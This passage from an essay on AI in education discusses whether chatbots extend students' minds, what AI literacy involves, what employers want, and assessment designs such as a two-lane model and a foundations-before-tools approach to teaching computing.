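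In a later paper, *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) imagine that Inga also carries a notebook and looks up the museum's address in it, although she could have remembered it. They see no reason why her memory should stop the notebook from counting as part of her mind. Many people who work out 777 × 999 on paper could do it in their heads. So a student can learn to do something unaided and later let AI do it, and the AI counts no less as an extension of their mind.

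### Does a chatbot qualify?

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make the notebook such a clear case. The table compares a chatbot with each.

| Otto and his notebook | A student and a chatbot |
|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | True of heavy users |
| He can get at the information easily | Usually true, but not in a supervised exam or during an outage |
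| He accepts what he reads automatically | Often true, but unwise |
| He consciously accepted the information earlier, which is why it is there | False, because the chatbot writes things the student has never seen |

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a person must have accepted a belief in the past, but they regard the other three features as crucial. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail on several counts, unless its user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Many people who use chatbots every day now fit that description.

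Automatic acceptance causes the most trouble. Otto does not check his notebook, and does not need to if he wrote it carefully. Margondai and colleagues point out that an AI's answer is the kind of thing a person should check. A student who checks is treating the AI as an expert to consult, and the AI is not part of the student's mind. A student who doesn't check is more like Otto, but also like the people in Shaw and Nave's experiments, who usually gave the AI's answer when they had asked for its help and it was wrong.

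A defender of the extended mind could reply that nobody checks their own memory either, though it is often wrong, so accepting an AI's answers automatically would be reasonable if it made fewer mistakes than memory does. This seems right for a growing number of questions. But people often notice when a memory is hazy, whereas language models in tests published in 2024, cited by Margondai and colleagues, mostly claimed to be 80% to 100% confident whether or not they were right. Newer models' stated confidence may be more accurate.

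The other difference is that Otto wrote the notebook himself. In an experiment in which 54 people wrote essays, 83% of those using a chatbot could not accurately quote from the essay they had just finished. Researchers have since published criticisms of the study's analysis, so the figure may be unreliable. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate concept for drawing and writing with generative AI because these activities differ from ordinary cognitive extension. It discusses creative atrophy and alienation among the risks.

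José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold avoid the problem of automatic acceptance by speaking of "AI extenders", which can add to a person's abilities without being trusted blindly. Margondai and colleagues prefer this account. Extenders have their own dangers, including weakening the ability they extend, making people dependent on them, and being used to manipulate people. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* applies a related theory, distributed cognition, which studies how people and their tools divide up mental work. How that work is divided may be the more useful question for schools, because students learn from the parts they do themselves.

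### Something outside the tool

Clark remains optimistic. In an interview quoted by Downes, who writes about learning and technology, he expects people to get used to extending their minds with personalised AI. But he has also told New Scientist that depending on online services makes people vulnerable, because a power cut or cyberattack could take those services away.

The usual objection to the extended mind thesis is that external memory can contain errors, which are harder to notice than outages. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto whose notebook wrongly puts the museum on 51st Street. By their account, Twin Otto now believes something false, and nothing in the notebook can correct him. New Scientist describes a real case from 2019, in which researchers at the University of Waterloo had volunteers type out a list of words to help them remember it. When the list later contained a word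 that was not originally on it, the volunteers were highly confident that the word had been there all along.

Twin Otto will find out that his notebook is wrong when he walks to 51st Street and sees no museum. A check on a tool can come from the world, as it does here, or from another person or a different tool, including another AI if its mistakes differ, rather than from the user's own memory. Running a program shows whether it crashes, and someone who knows no medicine can ask a second doctor. Judging a tool does take something outside it, but that doesn't mean every user needs to be competent without the tool.

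The user's own knowledge is still hard to replace, because a person has to suspect a problem before looking for a second opinion, and Li's beginners often didn't suspect one. Some mistakes also don't show until it is too late. A bridge with a faulty load calculation, for example, may stand for years before it fails.

### What AI literacy consists of

People who want schools to teach "AI literacy" mean several things by it. Salazar-Gómez and Sarma complain that discussions of AI in education mix up how AI affects learning, how to teach people to use it, and which other skills, such as critical thinking, AI makes more important. Duri Long and Brian Magerko's commonly used 2020 definition covers evaluating AI critically, communicating and collaborating with it, and using it as a tool.

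Arnell (2026) argues in *Our agency over our words is central to our agency over ourselves* that AI is easy to learn to use. Arnell, an English professor at Lake Forest College, struggles with spreadsheets and took a year to discover how to edit a text message, but she learned to use chatbots in about a day. A person who gets stuck can ask the chatbot how to use it. She concludes that class time should go to reading, arguing and writing, which take years to learn. She is defending her own subject, and her experience does not show that everybody learns to use chatbots so fast.

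Using AI well is harder than just using it, as the wide spread of quiz scores among Shen and Tamkin's AI users suggests. A teacher can tell students in a minute to ask questions about whatever the AI writes for them. But it is harder to get them to keep doing it when a deadline is near, and a course on learning with AI would probably have to spend most of its time on that.

Technical skill with a particular tool may not last long. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt raised a model's score on a set of arithmetic word problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. Current models work step by step without being prompted, so a student who learned this trick in 2022 would get little use from it now, while one who used the time to learn percentages can still use them. Describing a task precisely and breaking it into parts will probably stay useful for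 longer, but both depend partly on knowing the subject.

### Can general training catch errors in an unfamiliar subject?

People can find some AI errors with little subject knowledge. Anyone can learn to check whether a court case cited by a chatbot exists, to ask for sources, and to distrust answers that change when the question is repeated. But deciding whether a real case supports the argument takes legal knowledge, just as the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study needed medical knowledge to judge the assistant's citations.

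General warnings may also make people doubt everything more. A student who barely knows a subject might have a d′ of 0.5 on the scale that Gan and Gan use for reviewers. If they reject 10% of the AI's correct answers, they catch 22% of its wrong ones. A lesson on AI's unreliability might make them more suspicious without making them better at telling the two apart, so that they reject 40% of the correct answers and catch 60% of the wrong ones. A student who knows enough to have a d′ of 2 catches 76% of the wrong answers while rejecting only 10% of the correct ones.

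Nobody knows how closely real AI literacy courses follow this pattern, though training did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from wrong advice. In a survey that Margondai and colleagues cite, 319 people described 936 uses of generative AI at work, and those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. *Redistributing Epistemic Labor*, a study of medical education, concludes that students' prior knowledge affects how well they use language models. *The association between generative AI use and university students’ critical thinking* calls the wider literature unsettled, with some studies finding that AI makes students think less and others finding small to medium gains in complex thinking.

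Digital Promise, an education nonprofit, summarises one of its webinars in *AI Creates an Opportunity to Prioritize Durable Skill Building* (2026). At the webinar, 'Joba Adisa of Stanford recommended teaching students to ask whether the AI is correct. The advice is sensible, but students also need some way to answer that question.

### What employers ask for

Employers want people who can use AI, but they ask for general abilities at least as often. The World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,000 large employers for its *Future of Jobs Report 2025*. Seven in ten called analytical thinking essential, more than named any other skill. They expected AI and big data skills to grow fastest. Their survey answers may not match whom they hire.

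Job advertisements are more direct evidence of what employers look for. In a 2024 OECD paper, Andrew Green analysed the skills listed in online vacancies and concluded that most workers whose jobs AI affects will not need specialised AI skills, such as machine learning. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employers mostly wanted management and business skills. Most of these vacancies predate the spread of chatbots, so they cannot show how much employers now value everyday skill with AI.

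The premise that graduates will always have AI was not yet true of most jobs a year ago. In late 2025, 21% of American workers told the Pew Research Center that AI did at least some of their work, up from 16% a year earlier. The share is probably higher now and will probably keep rising, which is a good reason to teach students to use AI before they graduate. Schools would still have to decide how many hours that takes and whether to take those hours from algebra.

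### Testing the person and the tool together

People who raise this objection also want schools to test students while they use AI. This is hard because the examiner has to know what the AI would have scored alone. Suppose an AI gets 85 on a project. If every student who uses it gets between 84 and 86, the examiner learns almost nothing about the students from their marks. A student using the AI can even do worse than the AI alone, as the dermatologists did on average.

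A useful test of students working with AI needs tasks where the student makes a difference. The examiner could choose problems that AI alone handles badly, but would have to replace them as the models improved. Or the examiner could give students AI-written work with planted errors. This would prepare students well for overseeing AI, and those who knew the subject would probably do best. The test would still need supervision, because students could otherwise ask another AI to find the errors.

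### Two lanes

The University of Sydney tries to serve both aims with a two-lane model of assessment. In the secure lane, staff supervise students in person and control whether they can use AI. These assessments certify what each student can do. In the open lane, students may use AI, and teachers help them use it productively. The university accepts that it cannot enforce a ban on AI in work students do at home.

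This avoids the weakness of rules that nobody can check. Danny Liu, who helped design the model, wrote a 2025 article with Thomas Corbin and Phillip Dawson that distinguishes changes to instructions from changes to the task itself. Telling students not to use AI changes only the instructions, which a student under pressure can ignore. Questioning students in person about their work changes the task.

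Staff still have to decide which skills belong in the secure lane. A chemistry department might put reading a spectrum there and leave report writing open, while a history department might do nearly the reverse. The model also doesn't ensure that students learn from work in the open lane. The Chinese students outsourced their homework even though they had supervised exams ahead of them. Salazar-Gómez and Sarma recommend a similar split for different reasons, with unsupervised work mainly formative and only a limited amount counting towards certification.

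### Foundations before tools

Another arrangement divides the work by time. *Foundations Before Tools*, a 2026 report by Mısır at Duke Kunshan University in China, describes changes to five computing courses. While teaching a four-day introduction to programming to about 100 students, most of them beginners, Mısır had noticed that almost all of them asked AI before trying a problem or asking a classmate. Mısır asks how students with no foundation can learn to judge whether an AI's answer makes sense.

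Mısır checks that students have the basic knowledge before letting them use the tool. Beginners solve problems on paper first, often in pseudocode, which sets out a program's steps in plain words. They then write code in a simple text editor that does not correct or complete it. Mısır encourages them to move to professional software only when their foundations are secure. Paper exams test the basics without AI. For homework, students have to explain when and why their code might fail, and in project meetings they have to point to the code that meets a requirement and defend their choice of algorithm.

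In the databases course, students can use AI to design the user interface or invent test data, but they have to decide for themselves how to organise the database, because that is what the course teaches. A separate four-day course teaches students to design algorithms with AI by refining prompts, testing the output and diagnosing failures. Mısır believes that teaching people to work with AI is more valuable than teaching them to work without it, and sees learning the foundations unaided as the way to prepare them for that.

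Mısır's report describes classroom observations but contains no measured results. The course on designing algorithms had not yet run, and some of the changes, such as optional ungraded homework, were still plans. Mısır also notes that students use AI for many tasks despite the rules in every syllabus. The best support for the sequence comes from other evidence. Beginners gain most from structured help and are the worst at noticing when AI misleads them. The fourth-grade calculator result also supports the sequence. None of this shows how long the foundation stage should last, and requiring students to wait until they are "ready" could keep weaker students from AI tutors that would help them.

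Arnell would go further and keep AI out of a whole part of the degree. She proposes for-credit writing workshops where students work through every stage, from brainstorming to editing, with a teacher present.

| Arrangement | What students do unaided | What they do with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | Whatever staff decide to certify without AI | Most other coursework |
| Foundations before tools | The basics, and the decisions each course exists to teach | Supporting tasks at first, then joint work |
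| Writing workshops without AI | Every stage of writing | Writing outside the workshop, if the teacher allows it |

### Choosing what to keep

Schools have dropped skills before. Few students now learn to find a square root by hand or look up logarithms in a printed table, and nobody seems to miss either skill. Schools still teach students to estimate whether an answer is roughly the right size, because people with calculators need to do that. A sensible way to choose which skills to keep is to ask which ones later learning depends on, which ones people need to notice mistakes that no quick test would reveal, and which ones take too long to learn once the need arises.

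Once students in a statistics course have calculated a standard deviation by hand a few times, further practice fails these tests, because software does it correctly and a wrong result is easy to recompute. Understanding why a positive result from a good medical test can still be wrong passes them. It takes time to learn, other ideas build on it, and an AI that leaves the healthy people out of the calculation will produce a plausible but wrong answer. Choosing a method that suits the data passes for the same reasons. Writing the code for a chart probably doesn't, unless the student wants to become a programmer.

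A course with three hours in class and six hours of private study a week has room for both solving problems unaided and learning to work with AI. One 75-minute lesson a week without devices uses about 14% of those nine hours. The lesson will still displace something, and schools with crowded timetables have less room for it than universities do. Critics are right that students need time to practise with AI, but most of their homework time already goes to that.
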